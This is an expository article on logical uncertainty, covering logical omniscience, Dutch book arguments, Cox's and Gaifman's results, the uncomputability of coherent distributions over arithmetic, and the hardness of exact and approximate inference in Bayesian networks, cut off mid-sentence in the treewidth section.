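# Logical uncertainty and the limits of probability theory in systems with many parameters

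## What is logical uncertainty, and what does probability theory assume about the reasoner?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, someone who has read all of a computer program but not run it may still be unsure what it will print. Empirical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that only observation can settle, such as whether a coin in the next room landed heads. Probability theory is the standard mathematical account of reasoning under uncertainty, and it handles the empirical kind well. It cannot represent the logical kind, because it assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs.

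Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the mathematical foundations of AI safety, compared empirical and logical uncertainty in 2015. If a program is sealed in a box, an observer who can feed in inputs and watch the outputs but cannot see the program has empirical uncertainty about what the box will do next. Unlimited powers of deduction would not remove this uncertainty, because many different programs fit the outputs so far. An observer who has read the program and understands every line may still have logical uncertainty about what it will print, because working that out takes more steps than the observer has time for. The abstract of their paper, reproduced in MIRI's *New report* (2015), describes a logically uncertain reasoner as one who can reason as if they know a program "without knowing what the program outputs".

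Their example is a program that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, using fewer than a googol (10^100) symbols. It prints either "proof found" or "no proof found". The program can be short and simple enough for a student to follow. One of its two outputs was logically impossible from the start, but in 2015 nobody could tell which. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that a proof now exists and takes up about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, so the answer is "proof found". Mathematical reasoning settled the question without anyone running the search, which would outlast any computer.

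Most practical problems involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. A poker player can be empirically uncertain about an opponent's hidden cards and logically uncertain about which hands the visible cards can make, if they have not worked that out. Uncertainty can also be almost entirely logical. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a reasoner who is certain of the exact mathematical description of its universe, including the physics and starting conditions, but unsure of most of what that description implies.

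### The rules of probability

Probabilities can attach to sentences of a formal language. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the axioms for this case are:

- P(A) ≥ 0 for every sentence A.
- P(T) = 1 if T is a logical truth.
- P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) if A and B are logically incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be true.

The conditional probability of A given B is P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. Bayes' rule follows in one line. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the products P(E | H) × P(H) and P(H | E) × P(E) both equal P(H and E), so

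P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. P(E) is the sum, over H and its rivals, of each hypothesis's prior times the probability it gives to the evidence.

Suppose a coin is either fair or two-headed, with a prior of 1/2 for each, and it lands heads three times in a row. The two-headed hypothesis gives this evidence probability 1 and the fair one gives it 1/8, so the posterior for "two-headed" is 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 8/9. The calculation assumes that the reasoner knows what each hypothesis implies about the evidence, which is easy to satisfy here because anyone can see what each implies about three tosses. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points out that Bayesian methods were first used in just such cases, with a short list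 of hypotheses and transparent logical relations between them and the evidence.

### Logical omniscience

Probability theory assumes that the reasoner gets logical facts right, because its axioms constrain the probabilities of sentences according to which are logical truths and which are logically incompatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a weaker and a stronger form of the second axiom. The weaker form requires probability 1 only for tautologies (the truths of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if"), while the stronger form requires it for every logical truth. Even the weaker form requires a reasoner to recognise every tautology, however long.

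It follows that logically equivalent sentences must have the same probability. If A and B are equivalent, then A and not-B are incompatible, and "A or not-B" is a logical truth. So P(A) + P(not-B) = 1, and since P(B) + P(not-B) = 1 as well, P(A) = P(B). Similarly, if A implies B, then P(A) cannot be higher than P(B). A reasoner who gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic must also give probability 1 to every theorem that follows from them, however long its shortest proof. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, because the reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

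The axioms of probability can rule out a sensible estimate, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. A person who has not computed the digit would naturally give this claim a probability of about 10%, since there are ten digits and no reason to favour any of them. But if the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, its probability must be 0. The axioms therefore permit only 1 or 0, depending on the digit.

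Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this difficulty back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. Leonard Savage, who did much to build the modern theory of personal probability, complained that a person obliged to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's complaint in 1967 and thought the problem arose for logical consequences of every sort.

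Probability theory cannot allow 50% for "the digit is odd" and keep the rest of its rules unchanged. Suppose the digit is even. Then "the digit is odd" contradicts arithmetic, and every sentence follows from a contradiction. Since an implied sentence must be at least as probable as whatever implies it, every sentence now needs a probability of at least 50%. That includes "1 + 1 = 3" and each of the six claims about how a die will land, whose probabilities would then sum to at least 3 instead of 1. Hacking and others have proposed that the rule for implications should apply only once the reasoner has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what the probabilities should be before then, when the reasoner only suspects a connection.

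Omniscience also matters for learning from ordinary observations, because Bayes' rule needs P(E | H), and finding it requires working out what the hypothesis implies. Suppose a coin toss decided which of two programs went into a sealed box. One program always prints "odd". The other computes the 87,653rd digit of pi and prints "odd" or "even" to match. The box prints "odd". If the digit is odd, both programs would have printed this, so the probability that the box holds the always-odd program stays at 1/2. If the digit is even, only the always-odd program could have printed it, so the probability rises to 1. A person who has not computed the digit might reasonably give the pi program an even chance of printing "odd", which makes the probability 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. That seems the best answer available, but a reasoner who obeys the axioms and accepts arithmetic cannot give it. Demski and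 Garrabrant make the general point that without knowing a belief's consequences, one cannot tell how much credit to give it for its predictions.

To illustrate the clash with everyday judgment, Pettigrew describes a first-year student who has just learned truth tables and has to check Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), where the arrow means "if … then". The formula is a tautology, so the axioms require the student to be certain of it from the outset. The student instead starts out unsure and grows more confident as each of the table's four rows comes out true, and it would be odd to call this irrational.

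### The Dutch book argument

The best-known reason for insisting on the axioms is the Dutch book argument, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets at a reasoner's stated odds that loses the reasoner money whatever happens. The argument treats a probability as a price, so someone who gives a sentence a probability of 0.51 should be willing to pay up to 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise.

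The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a small case. An agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a sentence S and also 0.51 in not-S. A bookmaker sells the agent a $1 ticket on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the tickets will pay out, so the agent gets back $1 and is 2 cents down either way. Probabilities that break the axioms are open to a trap of this kind, and probabilities that obey them are not. Such probabilities are coherent, meaning that they fit some single probability distribution over the possible cases. (Researchers have since begun setting the same trap for AI models.)

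Applied to logical uncertainty, the Dutch book argument faults even people whose probabilities add up to 1. Suppose someone gives 10% to "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" and 90% to its denial. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can still arrange a certain loss. If the digit is not a 7, the bookmaker sells the person a $1 ticket on "it is a 7" for 9 cents. If it is a 7, the bookmaker sells a $1 ticket on "it is not a 7" for 89 cents. The person thinks either ticket is a bargain, but loses the full price. The ticket sold could never have paid, because the digit could not have been otherwise, so the loss counts as a loss "whatever happens". The bookmaker needed no inside information about the world and had only done a longer calculation. As Demski and Garrabrant observe, one can guard against every Dutch book only by knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs.

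Whether this shows a fault in the person depends on which possibilities "whatever happens" covers. Hacking suggests counting as possible everything the person has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, and Pettigrew adopts and extends this suggestion. Someone who has not computed the digit has not ruled out a world in which it is a 7 or a world in which it is not. Each ticket pays in one of those worlds, so the person does not face a sure loss and is not irrational. An agent who has noticed that S and not-S exclude each other can still be caught in the 2-cent trap, which seems right.

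This reply works, but it would spare a person who has reasoned about nothing from nearly all criticism, because that person has ruled out almost nothing. Pettigrew therefore adds a separate account of when it is irrational to remain ignorant, based on the value of what further thought would bring. He still holds that logical omniscience is a proper requirement for ideal agents with no limits on computing or storage. Some philosophers still defend it as the standard of ideal rationality. The dispute is over how much reasoners can learn from an ideal they will never meet.

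### Many parameters

So far, each difficulty has come from a single hard calculation, and the difficulty grows with the size of the problem. A parameter is a number that must be set to specify a model, such as one weight in a neural network. A full probabilistic description of even a modest system has a great many parameters.

Suppose a medical record has n yes/no entries, such as whether the patient has a fever or smokes. A joint distribution assigns a probability to each of the 2^n possible combinations of answers. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the last one follows from the others, which leaves 2^n − 1 numbers to specify. Three entries require 7 numbers, ten require 1,023, and thirty require more than a billion. A hundred entries, which is not many for a hospital file, require about 1.3 × 10^30.

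If all the entries were independent, n numbers would be enough, one for each. But independence is a strong assumption, and it is false for smoking and coughing. Logic also makes some combinations impossible (no number is both divisible by 4 and odd), and a coherent distribution must give these a probability of exactly zero. The impossible combinations are obvious when there are two or three entries, but with a hundred entries and a long list of rules connecting them, finding out which combinations are possible may take a calculation that nobody can finish. A reasoner can then be logically uncertain about which probabilities in its own table must be zero.

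Applying the theory to problems like these runs into four separate limits. The first is expression, or whether probabilities that obey the axioms can cover everything a reasoner might be unsure of, including mathematical statements. The second is computability, or whether any program, however slow, could produce the right numbers. Demski and Garrabrant note that none can for a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. The third is computing time, because a correct program may still need more time than anyone has once there are hundreds of variables. Faster machines ease only this limit. The fourth is dependence on the prior. The axioms give rules for getting from some probabilities to others, but apart from the fixed values of 1 and 0, they don't specify where to start. When there are many parameters and few observations, the starting point may decide the answer.

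## Can probabilities be given to every mathematical statement?

The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that probability theory is an extension of logic, with truth and falsehood at the ends of a scale of certainty. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (Jaynes, 1990), he held that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to any physical tendency. In a later book he called the rules of probability "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. If he was right, the rules should cover inference about mathematics too. He relied mainly on a theorem that Richard Cox published in 1946.

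### Cox's theorem

Cox did not start from probabilities. He wrote A | X for the plausibility of a statement A given the information X, and asked what rules any sensible system of plausibilities would follow. The computer scientist Kevin Van Horn gives a simplified version of the assumptions in *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic* (2017). The main ones are:

- A plausibility is a single real number.
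- Logically equivalent statements have the same plausibility, and no statement is more plausible than a tautology.
- The plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and never rises when that of A rises.
- The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of B and that of A given B, through a continuous function that increases with both.
- Plausibilities come in enough different values to leave no gaps in the range.

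Cox concluded that the plausibilities in any such system can be converted to numbers from 0 to 1 that obey the laws of probability, without changing their order. For example, someone who always reported the square of a probability would need an unusual rule for "not", but taking square roots would restore the usual one.

Van Horn (2003) acknowledges in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference* that researchers have long argued over these requirements. A commenter on his website, Bayesium Analytics, objects to requiring that plausibility be a single number, since some rival theories use a pair. Van Horn replies that a newer theorem of his does not need this assumption. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (Van Horn, 2017) starts from four requirements, each of which preserves a property of ordinary propositional logic. One is that irrelevant information leaves plausibilities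 unchanged. Together, the four requirements imply the laws of probability and set a statement's probability equal to the share of possible cases in which it is true. If all one knows is "a or b", three of the four combinations of truth values for a and b remain possible. Since a is true in two of them, its probability is 2/3.

Neither theorem helps with logical uncertainty, because both assume logical omniscience by requiring equivalent statements to have equal plausibility. Both also cover only propositional logic, which is not enough for mathematics.

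### "All" and "some"

David Chapman, who has a doctorate from MIT and a background in AI research, argued against Jaynes's claim in his essay *Probability theory does not extend logic*, on the website Meaningness. Propositional logic treats each statement as an indivisible unit. It cannot derive "Socrates is mortal" from "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" because it cannot represent what the three statements have in common. Predicate logic allows this inference because it has names for objects, properties and relations, along with the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". Almost any interesting mathematical statement uses quantifiers. For instance, "there is no largest prime" means that for every number there exists a larger prime.

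Chapman's test case is the rule that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests make it 99% probable that Arthur is a father of a creature called Edward and 99% probable that Harold is, and there is a 1% chance that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. This should lower confidence in the rule, but Chapman holds that probability theory cannot be used to calculate by how much.

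Replying to Chapman in *Probability Theory Does Not Extend Logic?*, Van Horn (2017) accepts his main point, that probability theory does not extend predicate logic, and says he had thought this too obvious to mention. He adds that Jaynes was not versed in mathematical logic and failed to identify which logic he was extending. Van Horn sees predicate logic as a tool for building mathematical models and working out their properties. Separating logic from probability in this way is reasonable for applied statistics, but it leaves out uncertainty about what the model itself implies.

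Chapman is right about Cox's theorem, but his test case does have an answer. The axioms of probability can apply to whole sentences, quantifiers included, provided that "logical truth" covers the truths of predicate logic. The rule about fathers is false if Arthur is a father of Edward, Harold is too, and they are different individuals. Each of these three claims has a 1% chance of being false, so all three are true with a probability of at least 97%, and the rule can have at most 3%. (Someone who was nearly certain of the rule beforehand should have doubted the tests, and would not have reached 99% for both men.)

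Chapman also asks how to interpret a sentence that contains probabilities, such as "it is 80% probable that every snark has a 40% chance of being a boojum". He is right that mixing quantifiers and probabilities freely is hard. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) separate this problem from the problem of assigning probabilities to sentences from outside. Uncertainty about arithmetic raises only the second problem.

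Another reply to Chapman is that "all" is a long "and", which works when there are finitely many things. A commenter on Van Horn's post imagines a world of ten ravens and ten crows, each either black or white, which gives 2^20 (about a million) possible colourings. "All ravens are black" can then be written without a quantifier, as "raven 1 is black and raven 2 is black" and so on up to raven 10, and it is true in 1,024 of the colourings. But there are infinitely many whole numbers, so "every number has property B" would need an infinitely long "and", and sentences are finite. The axioms require only that the general claim be no more probable than "0, 1, 2, … and n all have B", for each n, and don't determine how much less probable it may be.

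### Gaifman's condition

The logician Haim Gaifman proposed a rule in 1964 that closes this gap:

P(every number has B) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0 has B and 1 has B and … and n has B).

The probability of "some number has B" is likewise the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer "or" statements. The rule makes the infinite "and" precise, and it suits arithmetic because every whole number has a name.

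A distribution can satisfy the ordinary axioms of probability and still violate Gaifman's condition. Hutter and colleagues describe one in which each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on has property B with probability 1, yet "every number has B" has probability 0. The distribution is coherent because a limited set of axioms about numbers can also be true of a structure that contains extra, "non-standard" numbers. The exception is one of these extra numbers, which have no names.

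Gaifman's condition matters for learning general laws from examples. Since a law implies each of its cases,

P(law | first n cases) = P(law) / P(first n cases).

Under Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards P(law) as n grows, so the ratio rises towards 1 if the law has a nonzero prior probability. By contrast, a reasoner who treats the colour of each raven as an independent coin toss still gives the next raven a 50% chance of being black after seeing a million black ones. This reasoner is also certain that a non-black raven exists, because the probability that the next m ravens are all black is 1/2^m, which approaches 0 as m grows. Hutter and colleagues point out that no number of black ravens will change this reasoner's mind.

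They also prove that a better prior exists. They list every sentence that is true in at least one world where every false general law has a counterexample among the named objects. For each sentence, they choose one such world in which it is true. The i-th world gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen worlds in which it is true. This prior satisfies Gaifman's condition and gives every sentence on the list a positive probability. But no computer could carry out this construction, because no algorithm can determine which sentences belong on the list.

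In pure arithmetic, Gaifman's condition rules out uncertainty. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that if a coherent distribution meets the condition and gives probability 1 to the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, then it gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. The proof starts with statements that a finite calculation can settle, such as "17 is prime". The axioms prove the true ones and refute the false ones, so these have probabilities of 1 and 0. The proof then turns to statements of the form "some number has B". Gaifman's condition makes the probability of such a statement the limit of the probabilities of the finite statements "0 has B, or 1 has B, or ... or n has B" as n grows. If some number k has B, the finite statement that reaches k has probability 1, and so does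 the whole claim. If no number has B, every finite statement has probability 0, and so does the whole claim. "All numbers have B" is the denial of "some number lacks B", so its probability is also 1 or 0. Repeating the argument for each further quantifier extends the result to every sentence of arithmetic.

A reasoner who satisfies the condition therefore knows every theorem and also every truth of arithmetic that the axioms can neither prove nor refute. Kurt Gödel proved in his incompleteness theorem of 1931 that such truths exist.

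### Why no formula can define such a distribution

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made two demands on any system that assigns degrees of confirmation to hypotheses. Its language must be rich enough to express the hypotheses of science, and its probabilities must be accessible. Putnam described such a system as a design for a learning machine. Mercier and colleagues ask whether one system can meet both demands. They count a language as rich if it includes at least arithmetic, and they treat computability as the ideal form of accessibility.

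Definability in arithmetic is a much weaker form of access than computability. A function is definable if its values can be specified by a formula that uses only basic arithmetical symbols, such as those for addition and multiplication, and the vocabulary of predicate logic. Every computable function is definable, and so are many that no program can compute. For example, a formula can express "program p eventually stops", although no algorithm can decide this for every program.

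Distributions that give every arithmetical truth probability 1 fail even this weaker test. The proof by Mercier and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Give every sentence a code number, so that formulas about numbers can also describe sentences.
2. Suppose that some formula defines the distribution P. For each code number s and each n, it picks out a fraction g(s, n) that is within 1/2^n of the probability of sentence s.
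3. Then "for every n, g(s, n) is within 1/2^n of 1" is also a formula of arithmetic, and it holds exactly when sentence s has probability 1.
4. Among sentences of arithmetic, P gives probability 1 to the true ones and 0 to the false ones. So this formula picks out exactly the true sentences.
5. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do that. If one could, it would be possible to construct a sentence that amounts to "the formula does not hold of my own code number", and this sentence would be true exactly if it were not true.

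Gaifman knew of the difficulty. In 1982 he and Marc Snir suggested requiring definability only for simple observational sentences, such as "the fiftieth swan is white", and leaving arithmetic in the background. They argued that the probabilities of these sentences determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that the definable part then does not cover the mathematically structured hypotheses that were the reason for wanting a rich language.

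Deleting Gaifman's condition from the list of axioms is also not enough to avoid it. Gaifman and Snir also assume that 0, 1, 2 and so on are the only objects, and Mercier and colleagues prove that the condition follows from this assumption. To avoid the condition, we have to define coherence by what can be proved from the axioms rather than by what is true of the ordinary numbers.

### Settling for provability

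The weaker demand is that theorems of the Peano axioms have probability 1, that sentences the axioms refute have probability 0, and that probabilities of incompatible sentences still add up. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explains that such a distribution is equivalent to a random choice among all the structures in which the axioms are true, including those with non-standard numbers. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it is true in the chosen structure. A sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute can therefore have a probability between 0 and 1. One example is the statement that the axioms never lead to a contradiction (assuming that they don't). But a statement about the value of a particular digit of pi must still have probability 1 or 0, because the axioms either prove or refute it.

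No program can compute a distribution that meets even this demand. If one could, we could use it to sort the sentences of arithmetic into two piles. We would compute each sentence's probability to within 1/4, then put the sentence in the "yes" pile if the result is above 1/2 and in the "no" pile otherwise. Every theorem would go into the "yes" pile and every refutable sentence into the "no" pile. The remaining sentences could go into either.

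We can write a program Q that applies this sorting procedure to the sentence "Q prints 0" and then does the opposite of what the result suggests. (Programs can refer to their own code by a standard technique.) If the procedure puts the sentence in the "yes" pile, Q prints 1. The axioms are strong enough to verify any finished run of a program, so they refute "Q prints 0", and the sentence belonged in the "no" pile. If the procedure puts the sentence in the "no" pile, Q prints 0, so the axioms prove the sentence and it belonged in the "yes" pile. The procedure sorts the sentence wrongly in both cases, so the distribution is not computable.

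Mercier and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different argument. Given a computable distribution, a program could go through all the sentences in order and accept either each sentence or its denial, always keeping the probability of everything accepted so far above zero. The accepted sentences would form a complete and consistent theory of arithmetic that a program can list, which Gödel's theorem rules out. They also show that no program can produce lower bounds that converge to the probability of every sentence. Such a program would also give upper bounds, since a lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A, and the two bounds together would make the probability computable.

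Mercier and colleagues do show that probabilities of this kind can be computable in the limit, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses for each sentence that eventually settles on the right value. Their construction goes through the sentences in order and accepts each one unless those already accepted refute it, in which case it accepts the denial. A program can do this provisionally by assuming that no refutation exists until it finds one, then revising its choices. The finished theory gives every sentence a probability of 1 or 0. Evidence could never change such probabilities, so the researchers average several theories that start from different assumed observations.

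This meets the demand for a rich language, but they don't think it meets the demand for accessibility. The program can't compute at any stage how close its current guess is to the final value. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they often know how fast their estimates converge, whereas here no rate of convergence is guaranteed. Another weakness of the averaging is that a general law that is false in every one of the chosen theories starts with probability 0, and no evidence can raise it.

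An earlier construction avoids this weakness. According to *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a series of posts, Abram Demski proposed a coherent distribution in 2012 that a program can approximate in the limit. The construction builds a theory by drawing sentences at random and keeping each one that is consistent with those already kept. Any consistent sentence could be drawn first, so each has a nonzero probability from the start.

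### What a computable reasoner can learn in the limit

Will Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that a computable reasoner cannot learn the truths of arithmetic over time, even as examples accumulate. MIRI released their technical report the following year. Their result concerns "for all" sentences and "for all, there exists" sentences. A "for all" sentence states that every number passes some test that a computer can run, as in "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". A "for all, there exists" sentence states that every number has a partner such that the pair passes a test, as in "for every number there is a larger prime". They showed that if a computable reasoner becomes certain of every true "for all" sentence in the limit, and meets some plausible coherence conditions, it must eventually give arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true "for all, there exists" sentences.

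If a program becomes certain of every true "for all" sentence, it must end up giving some true "for all, there exists" sentences a probability below 1%. When a "for all, there exists" sentence is false, some number k has no partner. "k has no partner" is a true "for all" sentence, so the program becomes certain of it, and the probability of the false sentence falls to 0. If every true "for all, there exists" sentence ended up with a probability of at least 1%, one could tell the true ones from the false ones in the limit by watching whether their probabilities settle above or below 0.5%. By a standard result in computability theory, no program can do this, even if it may revise each answer any finite number of times. The same argument works for any other threshold above 0.

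When the language includes arithmetic and the only numbers are the ordinary ones, the distribution of Hutter and colleagues gives every arithmetical truth probability 1, because it satisfies Gaifman's condition. No program can therefore approximate it. A computable reasoner that approached it on the "for all" sentences would give badly wrong probabilities to some other sentences.

Mercier and colleagues note that probabilities can be computed if the language is restricted to sentences whose quantifiers cover only a limited range, such as "some number below 1,000 has B". A finite calculation can settle every such sentence. They reject the restriction as draconian because it excludes nearly every general law.

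Anyone who keeps the language of arithmetic has to give up either computability or full coherence. Giving up computability leaves a standard of perfect reasoning that no machine or person can apply. Giving up full coherence means a theorem can have a probability below 1 until the reasoner finds a proof, or at least good evidence. Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring a relaxation close to Hacking's, in which a reasoner must be certain of B only once it has learned both A and "A implies B". Logical induction also gives up full coherence. Its probabilities are computable at every stage but become coherent only in the limit.

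## Why does exact probabilistic reasoning become infeasible as variables are added?

With finitely many yes/no variables, a coherent distribution is always computable, because a program can answer any question about it by going through the possible cases one at a time. The obstacle is the number of cases. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this with a salad bar of 30 ingredients. Some good ingredients taste bad together, so finding the best salad by brute force means judging all 2^30 − 1 combinations, which would take about 34 years at one per second. Each added ingredient doubles the work. A judge working a million times faster could handle only about 20 more ingredients in the same time.

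A full table of probabilities for 30 yes/no variables has 2^30 entries, or about a billion. A much shorter description can often represent the same distribution, but calculating probabilities from it can still require a lot of computation.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network, or belief network, describes a joint distribution by recording which variables depend directly on which. An arrow runs from A to B if B depends directly on A, and A is then a "parent" of B. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a small table that gives its probability for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete case is the product of one entry from each table:

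P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1 | parents of x1) × … × P(xn | parents of xn).

Suppose smoking affects the chance of bronchitis, bronchitis affects the chance of a cough, and smoking has no other effect on coughing. If 20% of people smoke, 30% of smokers have bronchitis and 80% of people with bronchitis cough, then the probability that someone smokes, has bronchitis and coughs is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.048.

A yes/no variable with k parents needs 2^k numbers, one for each combination of the parents' values. If each of 30 yes/no variables has at most three parents, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, instead of more than a billion. This assumption is much weaker than complete independence, because any two variables can still be related through a chain of arrows.

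Inference means computing the probability of some variables given the observed values of others, such as the probability that a person who coughs is a smoker. The network directly gives the probability of each complete case, but most questions concern many cases at once. In a network of 30 binary variables, the obvious way to find the probability of a cough is to add up the probabilities of the 2^29 cases that include one.

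### Writing a logical formula as a network

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard, which makes it very unlikely that any method is fast on every network. The proof works because a network can encode a logical formula, as Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains. Take the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", and build a network as follows:

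1. A, B and C have no parents, and each is true with probability 1/2.
2. D has parents A and B. Its table gives probability 1 if at least one of them is true, and 0 otherwise, so D stands for "A or B".
3. E has parents A and C, and its table makes it true exactly when "not A or C" is true.
4. F has parents D and E, and is true exactly when both of them are.

Each of the eight assignments of true and false to A, B and C has probability 1/8. If A is true, the formula requires C to be true, and B can be either. If A is false, the formula requires B to be true, and C can be either. Four assignments therefore satisfy the formula, so P(F) = 4/8. Multiplying the probability of D (3/4) by that of E (3/4) gives 9/16, which is wrong because D and E both depend on A.

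For a formula F with n variables, P(F) is the number of assignments that satisfy it divided by 2^n. Anyone who can tell whether P(F) is above 0 can therefore tell whether F can be satisfied. This is the satisfiability problem, one of the hardest in NP, the class of yes/no problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check. ("Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³.) A quick method for satisfiability would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists, a conjecture they write as P ≠ NP. A problem at least as hard as everything in NP is called NP-hard.

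The exact value of P(F) also gives the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Counting problems of this kind make up a class called #P, and *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) describes inference as hard for #P and therefore for NP. Counting satisfying assignments appears to be much harder than deciding whether one exists. In the example, one satisfying assignment shows that P(F) is not 0, but finding that it is 4/8 requires counting them all.

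Each variable added to a formula doubles the number of possible assignments, but the network stays small. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and 400 clauses, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. The network needs 100 variables with no parents, 400 for the clauses, and 399 "and" variables that join the clauses two at a time. Its tables hold fewer than 5,000 numbers, yet the formula's variables have 2^100 possible assignments. Someone who wrote down every number in the tables would still be logically uncertain about P(F), even though those numbers determine it.

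Exact reasoning can remain hard even when the goal is only to find the most probable assignment of values to the variables, not to compute a probability. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves that this task is NP-hard in general, even when the size of the network's description is only proportional to the number of variables.

### Approximate answers

A doctor rarely needs a probability to ten decimal places, so an estimate with guaranteed accuracy might be enough, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that computing one is NP-hard for arbitrary networks and observations. This holds whether the guarantee is absolute (within a margin ε of the true probability) or relative (within a factor of 1 + ε).

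Estimating P(F) to within a fixed factor is hard because the estimate must be 0 when P(F) is 0 and positive otherwise, so computing it also determines whether the formula F can be satisfied.

Estimating a probability to within a fixed absolute error is hard when the probability is conditioned on observations. Suppose a method could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.4. We treat "F is true" as an observation and estimate the probability that A is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the true probability is at least 0.1, so some satisfying assignment makes A true, and we set A to true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the true probability is below 0.9, so some satisfying assignment makes A false, and we set A to false. We then do the same for each remaining variable, adding the values already set as observations. If F can be satisfied, the resulting assignment satisfies it. If not,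 a quick check shows that the assignment fails. A method with even this loose guarantee would therefore solve the satisfiability problem. Huggins adds that randomized methods that occasionally fail face the same barrier, unless such methods can solve every problem in NP.

Approximation is easy when there are no observations and absolute accuracy is enough. A program can draw random values for the variables, parents first, and count how often F is true. Ten thousand draws usually give P(F) to within 0.01, however many variables there are. When there are observations, draws that don't match them are useless. If F is observed to be true and only one assignment in 2^100 makes it true, a matching draw will almost never turn up.

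The other condition is that no probability in the tables is extreme. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that the hardness result holds for networks whose conditional probabilities may be arbitrarily close to 0. To test for this, take each value of each variable and divide the largest probability its table gives that value by the smallest. If people with bronchitis cough with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.1, the ratio for "cough" is 8. If every such ratio stays below a fixed power of the network's size, a randomised algorithm can estimate conditional probabilities with good relative accuracy in reasonable time. (The ratios for the observed variables multiply, so the method works best with few observations.)

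The tables for D, E and F violate this condition because they contain only 1s and 0s. Huggins concludes that approximation becomes difficult when variables are close to deterministic. Ordinary noisy relations, like the one between bronchitis and coughing, are easier to approximate than strict logical rules.

### Variable elimination and treewidth

Exact inference takes little computation on some networks, even large ones. Suppose 30 yes/no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before it. We can find the probability of the last by computing the probability of the second from that of the first, then the third from the second, and so on to the end, without adding up 2^29 cases. In the smoking example, if 10% of non-smokers have bronchitis, then P(bronchitis) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.14. If 10% of people without bronchitis cough, then P(cough) = 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.86 × 0.1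 = 0.198. Each step takes two multiplications, so the 29 steps in a chain of 30 variables take 58.

This method is called variable elimination. Peyrard, Cros and colleagues (2015), in *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models*, explain that it relies on the rule a × b + a × c = a × (b + c), whose right-hand side needs one multiplication instead of two. On a general network, the observed variables are first set to their observed values, and then the method repeats three steps:

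1. Choose a variable to remove.
2. Multiply together all the tables that mention it.
3. Add up the results over its possible values. This leaves a new table that covers its "neighbours", the variables that shared a table with it.

Removing a variable with k neighbours takes about K^(k+1) operations if every variable has K possible values. The order of removal can make an enormous difference. Suppose one disease causes 29 symptoms. Removing the disease first creates a table that covers all 29 symptoms and has more than 500 million entries. If the symptoms are removed first, each has only one neighbour, and no table covers more than two variables.

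For any order, we can note the largest number of neighbours that a variable has when its turn comes. The treewidth of the network, w, is the smallest value of this number over all possible orders. With the best order, inference on n variables takes at most about

n × K^(w+1)

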